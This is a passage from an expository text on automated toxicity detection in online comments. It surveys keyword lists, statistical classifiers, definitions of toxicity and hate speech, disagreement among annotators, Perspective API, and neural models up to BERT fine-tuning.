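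Logistic regression reduces the double counting by setting all the weights together. Its formula is

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ occurs in the comment and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the weight of that feature, and $b$ is a starting value that reflects the base rate. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the human labels as closely as possible. If "stupid" and "idiot" usually appear together, they share the credit instead of each receiving all of it. "Idiot" still has the same weight after "not" as it has anywhere else.

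The profanity classifier built by Sood and colleagues used a support vector machine. This method treats each text as a point in a space with one dimension for every word, and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Joachims' *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* argues that the method suits language because a classifier must weigh 10,000 or more words, nearly all of which carry a little information.

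Joachims' support vector machines scored about 86% on Reuters news stories, measured at the point where precision and recall are equal, compared with 72% for naive Bayes. On medical abstracts, the scores were 66% and 57%. Both tests sorted texts by topic, and topics have a more settled vocabulary than abuse.

In 2009, Yin and colleagues used a support vector machine to detect harassment. According to Mishra and colleagues, the features included each post's words, foul words and pronouns, and how closely it resembled neighbouring posts. The last feature gave the classifier some information about the conversation, which the methods above lack. The posts came from the games site Kongregate, the technology forum Slashdot and the social network MySpace. Depending on the site, harassment made up 0.87% to 3.3% of the posts, so the researchers had only about 40 to 65 examples from each, too few for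 a classifier to learn much about any but the most common insults.

### Pieces of words

The n-grams in a classifier can also be runs of characters. The three-character runs in "idiot" are "idi", "dio" and "iot". If a user writes "idiiot", a classifier based on words ignores it as an unknown word, but one based on characters still finds "idi" and "iot", so nobody has to write a rule for the misspelling.

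The method is limited because the classifier compares characters without any information that a 1 can stand for an "i". "Idiot" and "1d10t" have no three-character run in common, so training on the normal spelling doesn't help the classifier detect the disguised one. A disguise becomes easier to detect once similar ones appear in the training messages. For example, the classifier could learn from "id10t", which shares "d10" and "10t" with "1d10t".

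### Yahoo's comments

Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues tested these features on a much larger scale at Yahoo, using comments from Yahoo Finance and Yahoo News, in *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* (2016). Their definition of abuse covered hate speech, profanity and other derogatory language. Mishra and colleagues report that the main collections contained 759,402 Finance comments, of which 7.0% were abusive, and 1,390,774 News comments, of which 16.4% were. The researchers trained a regression model on 80% of each collection and tested it on the rest.

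The model combined sequences of three to five characters, single words and word pairs with several other kinds of feature. Some were counts, such as the number of capital letters, polite words and words on lists of insults. Others came from a parser that linked grammatically related words even when they were far apart. The model also used word vectors. With all the features, it had an F1 score of 0.795 on Finance and 0.817 on News, compared with 0.539 and 0.522 for a plain word list.

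They also tested the system on an earlier collection of about 950,000 Finance comments, 5.9% of them abusive. The results on this collection show more clearly where the improvement came from. AUC, in the last column, is the chance that a randomly chosen abusive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Features | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
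|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, any match counts | 0.557 | 0.519 | 0.537 | – |
| Word list with learned weights | 0.540 | 0.662 | 0.595 | 0.760 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.741 | 0.853 |
| Grammatical relations | 0.723 | 0.593 | 0.651 | 0.790 |
| Character n-grams | 0.821 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.904 |
| All features | 0.794 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.906 |

Learning a weight for each word on the list raised precision by 14 points and left recall almost unchanged. Recall rose only when the classifier could also use words that weren't on the list. Character n-grams alone did nearly as well as the full system, so the parser and other additions added a lot of work for little benefit.

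In *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, Mehdad and Tetreault (2016) compared characters and words as features for classifying the same comments, using a support vector machine with naive Bayes weights. Switching from words to characters raised recall from 60% to 72% and lowered precision from 84% to 83%. As expected, characters helped most with disguised words. Both methods missed subtle abuse and abuse that depended on rare words. Mehdad and Tetreault add that the advantage of characters may disappear on sites with little moderation, where people have no reason to disguise what they write.

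The labels on these comments came from trained raters, users' complaints and Yahoo's existing pattern detectors. A classifier that imitates the detectors can score well on the comments they labelled, so every method in the table probably scores somewhat higher than it would against purely human judgements.

Nobata and colleagues also prepared a cleaner test set of 2,000 comments, half of them abusive, and had three trained raters label each one. The classifier's F1 score was 0.839 on comments where all three raters agreed and 0.431 on the 234 where one dissented. Some of its apparent false positives were debatable, including a sneer about gay people in Indiana that two of the three raters had judged not abusive.

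### How a classifier ages

Vocabulary and news change, so a classifier may get worse if nobody retrains it. To measure this, Nobata and colleagues took a year of further comments and divided them, in order, into batches of 20,000. They compared three approaches:

- The original model, trained once on the main collection and never updated.
- A model trained only on the previous batch.
- A model trained on all the batches so far.

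The model trained on all the batches so far did best on both sites. By the last batch it was about five F1 points ahead of the original, despite being trained on fewer comments. Most of its improvement came in the first few batches. On News, a model trained on the previous 20,000 comments came within about five points of the original, which was trained on roughly 1.1 million, but on Finance it scored 10 to 15 points below the other two.

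Five points in a year is a modest loss, and language change may not explain all of it. According to Mishra and colleagues' figures, abuse made up 3.4% of the later Finance comments and 9.7% of the later News comments, far less than in the main collections. The updated model learned from batches with these lower rates, while the original was fitted to a higher rate of abuse. Either way, a fairly small supply of recent labels is more useful to an operator than a huge supply of old ones, but somebody has to keep producing them.

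### Labels and legibility

The main disadvantage of a classifier compared with a keyword list is that it continually needs new labels. This also slows the response to a new slur, which must appear in enough labelled comments before the classifier can learn to detect it.

Correcting a mistake is also harder. In principle, anyone can read the weights of these models and see which features raised a comment's score. But the software that Nobata and colleagues used had room for about 268 million weights, many of them for fragments such as "dio", so a moderator can't fix a wrongful removal by deleting one entry. Mishra and colleagues list this difficulty of interpretation as a drawback of learned features, and add that the features may capture only surface patterns.

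A statistical classifier gives each comment a score, instead of just reporting a match as a keyword filter does. A site can remove the comments with the highest scores, send the next group to a moderator and publish the rest, and it can move those boundaries without retraining the classifier. These classifiers also run quickly on ordinary computers. In the 2026/27 university lecture *Text Classification*, Bridge (2026) still lists filtering inappropriate content among the tasks for which a bag of words might be competitive.

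### The six test comments

The table assumes the 1,000 labelled comments from the worked example and a threshold of 50%.

| Comment | Careful human | Words | Character n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "You are not an idiot" | Leave up | Flag | Flag |
| "Your brain is a bowl of jello" | Flag | Leave up | Leave up |
| "I am a gay man" | Leave up | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data |
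| "I live in Scunthorpe" | Leave up | Leave up | Depends on the training data |
| "You are an 1d10t" | Flag | Leave up | Depends on the training data |

On these six comments, the classifiers do no better than a whole-word list. They have an advantage on longer comments, where many weak clues add up, but these six are too short to contain many.

The classifiers also introduce a new kind of uncertainty, because the labelled comments rather than the operator determine how naive Bayes treats the word "gay". If the other words are neutral, the classifier flags "I am a gay man" whenever more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, even if nobody intended that result.

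Character n-grams partly bring back the Scunthorpe problem, because the obscenity inside the town's name is a four-character run with a high weight. Training can reduce these errors by giving more weight to the run that begins with a space, which occurs in the swear word but not in "Scunthorpe". This works only if the labelled comments include enough harmless words containing the same letters.

The jello insult gets through both classifiers. If people began using it regularly and annotators labelled it as abuse, "bowl of jello" could get a high weight, but "Your head is full of porridge" would still pass.

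## How toxicity has been defined and labelled

A classifier learns to reproduce its annotators' answers, so its behaviour depends heavily on what its designers asked them. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked about flames, harassment, profanity, hate speech and toxicity. A comment that counts as abuse under one of these headings can be acceptable under another.

### How the target moved

The table applies each definition to three comments. "You are an idiot" is one of the six test comments, and the other two come from Sap and colleagues' *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), a study of how annotators' beliefs affect their ratings. The answers are interpretations of each definition's wording, and real annotators might disagree with some of them.

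| Target | Definition | "You are an idiot" | "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt" | "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flames (1997) | Insults or abuse | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Harassment (2009) | "systematic efforts by a user to belittle the contributions of other users" | Only as part of a pattern | No | No |
| Profanity (2012) | Profane words, including disguised ones | No | Yes | No |
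| Cyberbullying (2013) | Personal attacks on a single target | Yes | No | No |
| Hate speech (2017) | Hatred of a group, or an intent to insult or humiliate its members | No | No | Yes |
| Toxicity (2017) | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breach of a policy | Whatever the site's rules forbid | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

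A classifier trained on profanity labels would flag the complaint about mosquitoes and allow the remark about doctors, while one trained on hate speech labels should do the opposite.

Mishra and colleagues quote a definition of harassment from Yin's 2009 study that is hard to apply to a single post, because it includes the word "systematic", which describes a series of posts. Cyberbullying is easier to recognise. Mishra and colleagues report that annotators agreed 93% of the time on one collection from 2013, and explain that bullying usually has one target and involves open attacks. Sexism is more often implied and aimed at a whole group, and annotators agree on it much less.

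### Eleven criteria for racism and sexism

In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) tried to make hate speech easier to identify by replacing a general definition with a checklist. They searched Twitter for slurs and terms that often accompany abuse, such as "#MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. Of the 16,914 tweets they labelled, 3,383 were sexist, 1,972 were racist and the rest were neither.

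They based some of their eleven criteria on common sense, and others on an essay by Peggy McIntosh about the privileges of being white, which they turned round to describe how people without those privileges are treated. A tweet met the criteria if it did any of the following:

- used a sexist or racial slur
- attacked, silenced or negatively stereotyped a minority
- criticised a minority without a well-founded argument, or by means of a straw man
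- blatantly misrepresented the truth about a minority
- promoted hate speech or violent crime, or defended xenophobia or sexism
- supported a hashtag such as "#BanIslam"
- came from a user with an offensive screen name, if the tweet was ambiguous and on a related topic.

The checklist leaves much to the annotator's judgement. Anyone can check for a slur, but an annotator needs an opinion about the subject to decide whether a criticism is well founded.

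Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves, then asked an outside reviewer, a student of gender studies, to check their work. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tweets on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two people who each flag a tenth of all comments at random will agree on 82% of them. If two annotators who flag comments at that rate agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

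Waseem and Hovy reported high agreement with their reviewer (a kappa of 0.84), but the reviewer was checking existing labels and may have accepted some that a fresh annotator would not have chosen. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements. One disputed tweet told a contestant that everyone else "has fought hard too". Waseem and Hovy thought it singled out a woman, while the reviewer saw a remark about hard work. When the reviewer changed a label, the new label was nearly always "neither".

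Waseem later released a second collection labelled by other annotators, and 2,876 of its tweets were also in the first. According to Mishra and colleagues, agreement between the two sets of labels was low, with a kappa of 0.14. A classifier trained on one collection would therefore score poorly on the other, even if it had learned the first set of labels perfectly.

Another weakness of the first collection is that all 1,972 racist tweets came from nine users, who often tweeted about Islam. Fragments of "islam" and "muslim" were among the classifier's strongest signs of racism, although people also use these words in harmless tweets. The classifier may have learned to detect this topic as much as racism.

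### Separating hate speech from offensive language

Under Waseem and Hovy's first criterion, a rap lyric that calls women "hoes" counts as hate speech because it contains a sexist slur. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues wanted to distinguish such lyrics from real hostility. Their 2017 paper, *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to insult or humiliate its members, and added a second category for language that is offensive but not hateful.

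"Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language" (2017) used a sample of about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet. Their instructions told them to consider context and not to treat an offensive word as proof of hate speech. A majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets. The paper then used these labels to train a logistic regression classifier on the tweets' words, grammar and other features.

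| Label | Chosen by a majority | Chosen unanimously | Share the classifier called hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | 61% |
| Offensive only | 76% | 53% | about 5% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | about 2% |

Overall precision was 0.91 and recall 0.90, but for hate speech they were 0.44 and 0.61. The low precision is another effect of the base rate. In 10,000 of these tweets, the classifier would correctly identify about 305 of the 500 hateful ones, but it would also mislabel 5% of the 7,600 offensive ones as hateful, producing 380 false positives. These results may be too favourable, because the researchers trained the final model on the whole collection and then used it to label the same tweets.

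The annotators also found hate speech hard to identify. They were unanimous on about a quarter of the tweets that a majority labelled hateful, compared with about 70% of those that a majority labelled offensive. Some labels were probably careless. One tweet labelled as hate speech used a sexist swear word to describe curiosity, and another objected to the name of the Washington Redskins football team. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the annotators skimmed these tweets and reacted to single words.

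The annotators also tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist slurs as only offensive. The extra "offensive" category meant that less everyday swearing was mislabelled as hate, but it also trained the classifier to treat insults to women as less serious, as the annotators had.

In *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media*, Malmasi and Zampieri (2017) found a similar problem in a 14,509-tweet version of the collection. Their best classifier, which used four-character sequences, reached 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common label. It most often confused hate speech with offensive language. Hate speech made up 17% of this version, so its rarity in the larger one can't be the only cause of the confusion.

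### Ten opinions on each Wikipedia comment

Wulczyn and colleagues asked a narrower question: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Annotators could mark the attack as aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, quoted or reported, or of another kind. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among annotators.

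At least ten people judged each of the 115,737 comments. Annotators first had to pass a ten-question test, which excluded roughly the worst 2%. Even so, agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works when different people label different comments. Wulczyn and colleagues call this typical of crowdsourced studies of abuse.

A classifier can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other, so the researchers compared their classifier with human panels of various sizes. They had 8,000 comments labelled 20 times each. For every comment, they treated ten of the labels as the truth and used the average of up to ten others as the panel's prediction. The AUC column shows how well each predictor separated comments that the majority called attacks from the rest. The last column shows how well each predictor ranked comments by the share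 of people who called them attacks, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Predictor | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.885 | 0.536 |
| Three people | 0.955 | 0.648 |
| Five people | 0.971 | 0.683 |
| Ten people | 0.985 | 0.711 |
| Classifier | 0.972 | 0.660 |

The classifier beat a panel of three crowd workers on both measures and matched a panel of five on the first. This is impressive for a model that used only character n-grams, but it predicts the opinion of other crowd workers. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about their 4,053 annotators and warned that Wikipedia's own editors might interpret "personal attack" differently.

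They also tested two ways of turning ten opinions into a training label. If seven people called a comment an attack, the usual method recorded "attack", while the alternative recorded 0.7. For logistic regression on words, the alternative raised the rank correlation from 0.532 to 0.652. The AUC, which measures only how well the classifier predicts the majority's verdict, also rose from 0.946 to 0.956.

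### Perspective's "and" and the annotators' "or"

Perspective API grew out of this work with Wikipedia, but its main score measures toxicity instead of personal attacks. Under its published definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that at least ten crowd workers rated each comment, without seeing the surrounding conversation, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They also answered yes-or-no questions about profanity, sexual content, threats, insults and attacks on identity. The instructions gave eight examples and described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

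Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, argue that this "or" changes the meaning. By the published definition, a comment must meet both conditions to be toxic, while for the annotators either was enough. "This referee is a clown", posted on a football forum, is rude but unlikely to drive anyone away, while a calm statement of prejudice might drive people away without seeming rude. Both comments would be toxic only under the annotators' version.

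The criticism is logically fair, but it is hard to know how many labels the wording changed. Crowd workers may have relied more on the examples, or on their own idea of what "toxic" means. In a preliminary survey for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked people what they looked for when deciding whether a comment was toxic. About 60% of the 79 respondents mentioned insults or demeaning language, a third mentioned hate speech or attacks on identity, 19% mentioned profanity and 16% mentioned threats. Around a tenth mentioned comments that were off topic or not constructive. Leaving the discussion was not among the five themes the researchers identified.

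### Whether toxic comments drive people away

The second half of Perspective's definition is a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence for it is mixed. The best experiment so far is by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began six weeks of hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group. It hid any text that Detoxify, an open-source classifier, predicted at least three in ten annotators would call toxic.

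The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity score of what people saw by 73%. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, whereas it should have risen if toxic comments generally drove people away. They also saw 27% fewer advertisements there and spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

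In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments beneath them. This may reflect curiosity rather than enjoyment, as there were signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount they wanted.

Larger collections of real conversations support the same conclusion. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) found that toxic language "does not invariably discourage people from participating". According to City, University of London, the study analysed more than 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, using the definition of toxicity that refers to leaving a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter had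 larger and deeper reply trees. These are correlations, and a controversial subject could cause both the toxicity and the replies.

Most of the evidence that toxicity reduces participation concerns people who are attacked. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* links abuse directed at editors to a fall in their contributions. Wulczyn and colleagues cite a survey in which 54% of people who had been harassed on Wikimedia projects said they participated less afterwards. Mishra and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 13% of American internet users said they had stopped using a service after seeing other users behave abusively.

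These findings are compatible, because a hostile exchange can attract onlookers while driving away the person it targets. The browser experiment couldn't measure people who had already left social media, and it recorded time spent on a whole platform, not departures from particular discussions. Its results also don't imply that every way of reducing toxicity makes a platform lose users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study of Bluesky in which redesigned feeds exposed people to less toxic content without driving them away.

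Labelling is difficult because annotators have to guess how somebody else would react. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the definition treats readers' reactions, which vary, as a property of the text.

### Who the annotators are

To measure how much readers vary, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 Americans, who rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan on a five-point scale. Five people rated each comment, and at least one disagreed with the others on 85% of the comments. That figure is higher than it would be for ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose more of the comments that a pilot study had found divisive.

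Raters also disagreed about why a comment was toxic. When all five rated a comment toxic, they chose the same set of reasons, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time.

Some of the variation followed people's backgrounds. The next figures show how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, with the other measured traits held constant:

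| Trait | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them, compared with not important | × 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | × 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | × 1.48 |
| Is a parent | × 1.33 |
| Belongs to a racial or ethnic minority | × 1.13 |
| Has seen others targeted | × 0.78 |

Gender made no significant difference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets of abuse sympathise with other targets, while people who often witness abuse become used to it. Religion had the strongest effect, though few designers would think to balance it when recruiting annotators.

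Sap and colleagues studied how raters' beliefs, as well as their backgrounds, affect their judgments. They asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, then had 173 people rate a larger set of 571. Two Black raters, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post in the larger set. In both studies, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive. In the first study, Black raters found these posts only slightly more offensive than white raters did. A panel can therefore be racially mixed and still have its ratings skewed by its members' beliefs. In the second study, conservative raters also found posts in African American English more offensive than liberal raters did.

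### How a majority vote can flip

Suppose 45% of people who are not LGBTQ+ would call a certain comment toxic. Their odds of doing so are 45 to 55, or 0.82. Multiplying by Kumar and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.64 gives odds of 1.34 for LGBTQ+ people, which is a probability of 57%. The 1.64 is an average over many comments, so the gap for any one comment could be wider or narrower. The table shows what happens when a site draws its annotators at random from pools with different shares of LGBTQ+ people.

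| LGBTQ+ share of the pool | Share of the pool calling the comment toxic | Majority view of the pool | Chance that a panel of five votes "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | Acceptable | 41% |
| 16%, as in the survey | 47% | Acceptable | 44% |
| Half | 51% | Toxic | 52% |
| All | 57% | Toxic | 64% |

The label flips when the LGBTQ+ share passes about 40%. With only five annotators, even the first pool produces the "wrong" label 41% of the time by chance alone (last column).

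More annotators would solve the second problem. With 1,001 people from the first pool, the chance of a "toxic" verdict falls below 0.1%. But 1,001 people from the last pool would almost certainly reach the opposite verdict, so a larger panel makes each pool's answer more reliable but doesn't show which pool the site should have asked.

### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Many designers treat disagreement among annotators as noise, and some of it is. The annotators who labelled a complaint about curiosity as hate speech misread it rather than expressing a minority view. Averaging removes such errors, which is one reason ten people in the Wikipedia study predicted the majority's verdict much better than one person did. A site also needs a single answer to decide whether to publish or remove a comment.

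One argument for keeping raters' disagreement is that some of it is predictable. If religion, past harassment or racist beliefs shift people's ratings in a consistent direction, averaging more ratings preserves the shift and hides its source. A majority vote can also overrule the people a comment attacks. In the Wikipedia study, training on fractional labels improved the classifier even when it was tested against majority labels, so discarding minority ratings can lose useful information as well as be unfair.

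Keeping the individual ratings lets researchers decide later how much weight to give each annotator. Jigsaw published them for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites in which most comments had 3 to 10 raters. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, the company said that giving some annotators more weight because of their expertise or background might improve accuracy, but left this to future work.

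In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues proposed a way for a site's operator to choose whose judgments count. Their model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, using the text and what is known about that person. The operator specifies the makeup of a jury, such as half LGBTQ+ members. The program then picks annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. The operator can change the jury without collecting new labels, and can see which members would have dissented. In the worked example, an operator who asked for a half-LGBTQ+ jury would be openly choosing to treat the comment as toxic.

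The method makes the choice of judges visible, but somebody still has to choose them, and an operator could pick a jury to get a desired result. Demographic group is also only a rough predictor of a person's judgments. Kumar and colleagues improved Perspective's accuracy by 22% when they adjusted its threshold for each demographic group, and by 86% when they adjusted it for each person. Personal thresholds work well for filtering someone's own feed, but they don't help decide whether to remove a comment for everyone.

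Another response is to give annotators a rule to apply instead of asking for their opinions. If the rule is clear, a dissenting label is usually a mistake, and it is sensible to average the labels or retrain the annotators. If many careful annotators still disagree, the rule itself probably needs rewriting. Labels made this way record whether a comment breaks a policy, not how readers feel about it, and whoever wrote the policy has already decided whose feelings count.

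Moderators at *The New York Times* were recording why they rejected comments long before anyone used those labels for training. The newspaper shared 16 million moderated comments, dating back to 2007, with Jigsaw. Rieder and Skop list the resulting Perspective models, which detect spam, incoherence and attacks on an article's author, among other things. One flags "unsubstantial" comments, so a polite "Nice article!" could count against a user at the *Times* even though it isn't toxic under any definition.

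Trained staff assigned these labels by applying one newspaper's standards, but the labels were less precise than a designer would want. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the *Times*, recalled that moderators had rejected most comments under a single tag, "inflammatory", and said they would have used finer categories if they had known what the tags would be for. A classifier trained on such decisions also has to infer the policy from examples, and needs new ones whenever the policy changes.

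## Neural models, from word vectors to transformers

A statistical classifier has no weight for a word that never appeared in its labelled comments, and labelling takes time and money. Neural models reduce this problem by first learning about words from unlabelled text, which is almost free. A neural network turns one set of numbers into another using adjustable weights, often millions of them. Training changes the weights until the output matches the right answers as closely as possible. Early neural classifiers gave each word one fixed vector. Since 2018, most have used transformers, which compute a new vector for a word in every comment.

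### Word vectors

The simplest classifier of this kind takes four steps to build:

1. Collect a large amount of unlabelled text.
2. Give each word a vector, and adjust the vectors until they predict which words tend to appear near each other.
3. Average the vectors of the words in each labelled comment.
4. Train a classifier, such as logistic regression, on the averages.

In step 2, one common method hides a word and tries to guess it from its neighbours. It averages the neighbours' vectors to get $\bar{v}$, then gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary a probability of being the missing one:

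$$P(w \mid \text{neighbours}) = \frac{e^{\bar{v} \cdot u_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\bar{v} \cdot u_{w'}}}$$

Here $u_w$ is a second vector for the word $w$, and the product $\bar{v} \cdot u_w$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. After each guess, the program changes the vectors slightly to make the right word more probable. "Idiot" and "moron" fill the same gaps in sentences, so they end up with similar vectors, even though nobody has labelled either as an insult.

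Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. In this example, "idiot" is (0.9, 0.1), "moron" is (0.8, 0.2) and "nurse" is (0.1, 0.9), while common words such as "you", "an" and "not" are (0, 0). Annotators have labelled only the first two comments in the table. The classifier learns from these to flag a comment if the first number in the average of its word vectors is larger than the second.

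| Comment | Label | Average vector | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | Toxic | (0.225, 0.025) | 0.20 |
| "You are a nurse" | Acceptable | (0.025, 0.225) | −0.20 |
| "You are a moron" | None | (0.20, 0.05) | 0.15 |
| "You are not an idiot" | None | (0.18, 0.02) | 0.16 |

The classifier catches "You are a moron" even though it never had a label for "moron". It also flags "You are not an idiot", because "not" only dilutes the average. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, since the negated comment scores slightly higher than the real insult. Averaging also discards word order, so "You are an idiot, not a nurse" and "You are a nurse, not an idiot" have identical averages because they contain the same words.

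### A small gain at Yahoo

Djuric, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings*, tried word vectors on 56,280 hateful and 895,456 clean comments from Yahoo Finance. They used paragraph2vec, an extension of the method above that also learns a vector for each whole comment, instead of averaging word vectors. They then trained logistic regression on the comment vectors. Each vector had 200 numbers, while a bag of words needed 304,427, one for each word in the vocabulary.

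The vectors grouped related words. The nearest neighbours of "fck" included other spellings of the same word, other swear words and the less obvious "chit". But the classifier's AUC was 0.801, compared with 0.789 for plain word counts. Character n-grams, which are short sequences of characters, worked much better. Nobata and colleagues later tested them on a Yahoo Finance collection of the same size and with the same share of abuse, presumably the same comments, and got an AUC of 0.904.

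One likely reason is that a disguised word gets a good vector only if the same disguise is common in the unlabelled text. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2018), in *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection*, point out that many networks gave every unknown word the same vector, whether it was a disguised slur or a rare surname. Their own network builds a vector for an unknown word from its letters and the letters around it. The surrounding text matters because "cnt" means "cannot" in "I cnt undrstand this!" but is a sexist slur in other sentences. This improved results on tweets and on two sets of Wikipedia comments.

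### Networks that read words in order

Convolutional and recurrent networks replaced the averaging of word vectors. A convolutional network slides small filters along the comment. Each filter covers a few neighbouring words and outputs a high value for a particular combination, much like an n-gram that also matches similar words. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and updates a running list of numbers, so its final output depends on the order of the words. The influence of early words tends to fade in a long comment, so designers often ran a second network backwards through the text or added a layer that gave some words more weight than others.

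Jigsaw's 2018 competition on the data-science site Kaggle drew more than 4,500 teams, according to a participant's account, *Kaggle* (2018). Each of its Wikipedia comments carried up to six labels, such as "toxic", "insult" and "threat". Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) compared several classifiers in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, using 223,549 comments from the competition and the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected. The table gives the better result where they tried two sets of word vectors.

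| Classifier | F1, Wikipedia | F1, Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.747 | 0.746 |
| Logistic regression on characters | 0.776 | 0.764 |
| Convolutional network | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| Recurrent network, both directions, with attention | 0.783 | 0.791 |
| All classifiers combined | 0.791 | 0.793 |

With this many labels, logistic regression on characters scored less than one point below the best single network on Wikipedia comments. Combining the models improved results slightly more because they made different mistakes, especially on threats, which made up only 0.3% of the comments.

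### How attention changes the vector for "idiot"

A transformer doesn't pass information along the comment one word at a time. It compares each word directly with every other word, in a step called attention. For each word, the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, which are all vectors. To update the vector for "idiot", it multiplies the query for "idiot" by the key of every word in the comment, including "idiot" itself. The results are scores, which a formula turns into weights that add up to 1:

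$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{new vector} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The network also adds information about each word's position to its vector, so a "not" before "idiot" can get a different score from a "not" after it.

Suppose training has produced these scores for updating "idiot": 2 for "idiot" itself, 2 for an earlier "not", −2 for a later "not", 1 for "you" and 0 for every other word. Let the value vector be (1, 0) for "idiot", (0, 1) for "not" and (0, 0) for every other word.

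| Comment | Weight on "idiot" | Weight on "not" | New vector for "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | 0.61 | – | (0.61, 0) |
| "You are not an idiot" | 0.38 | 0.38 | (0.38, 0.38) |
| "You are an idiot, not a nurse" | 0.52 | 0.01 | (0.52, 0.01) |
| "You are a nurse, not an idiot" | 0.34 | 0.34 | (0.34, 0.34) |

A classifier can now separate the two insults from the two harmless comments by checking whether the second number is close to zero. It can also tell apart the two comments about the nurse, which was not possible with averaging.

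A real transformer adds the result to the word's previous vector, runs many such comparisons in parallel and repeats the process in a dozen or more layers. Training has to find weights that produce useful scores, and it doesn't always succeed. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test messages for hate speech detectors, showed that transformers still relied too much on particular words and did poorly on negated hateful statements.

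### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A transformer gets most of its information about language from pretraining. Google trained BERT, released in 2018, to fill in hidden words in a huge collection of books and web pages. A network that has to complete "You are not an ___, you are very clever" makes better guesses if it represents how "not" changes the sentence's meaning. Pretraining therefore gives the classifier a representation of whole sentences before it is trained on any labelled comments.

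Fine-tuning then adapts the network to moderation. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, describe a typical procedure. BERT places a marker at the start of each text, and after the last layer the marker's vector $h$, which has 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the text. A small new layer turns $h$ into one number per label, and a further formula turns these into probabilities:

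$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

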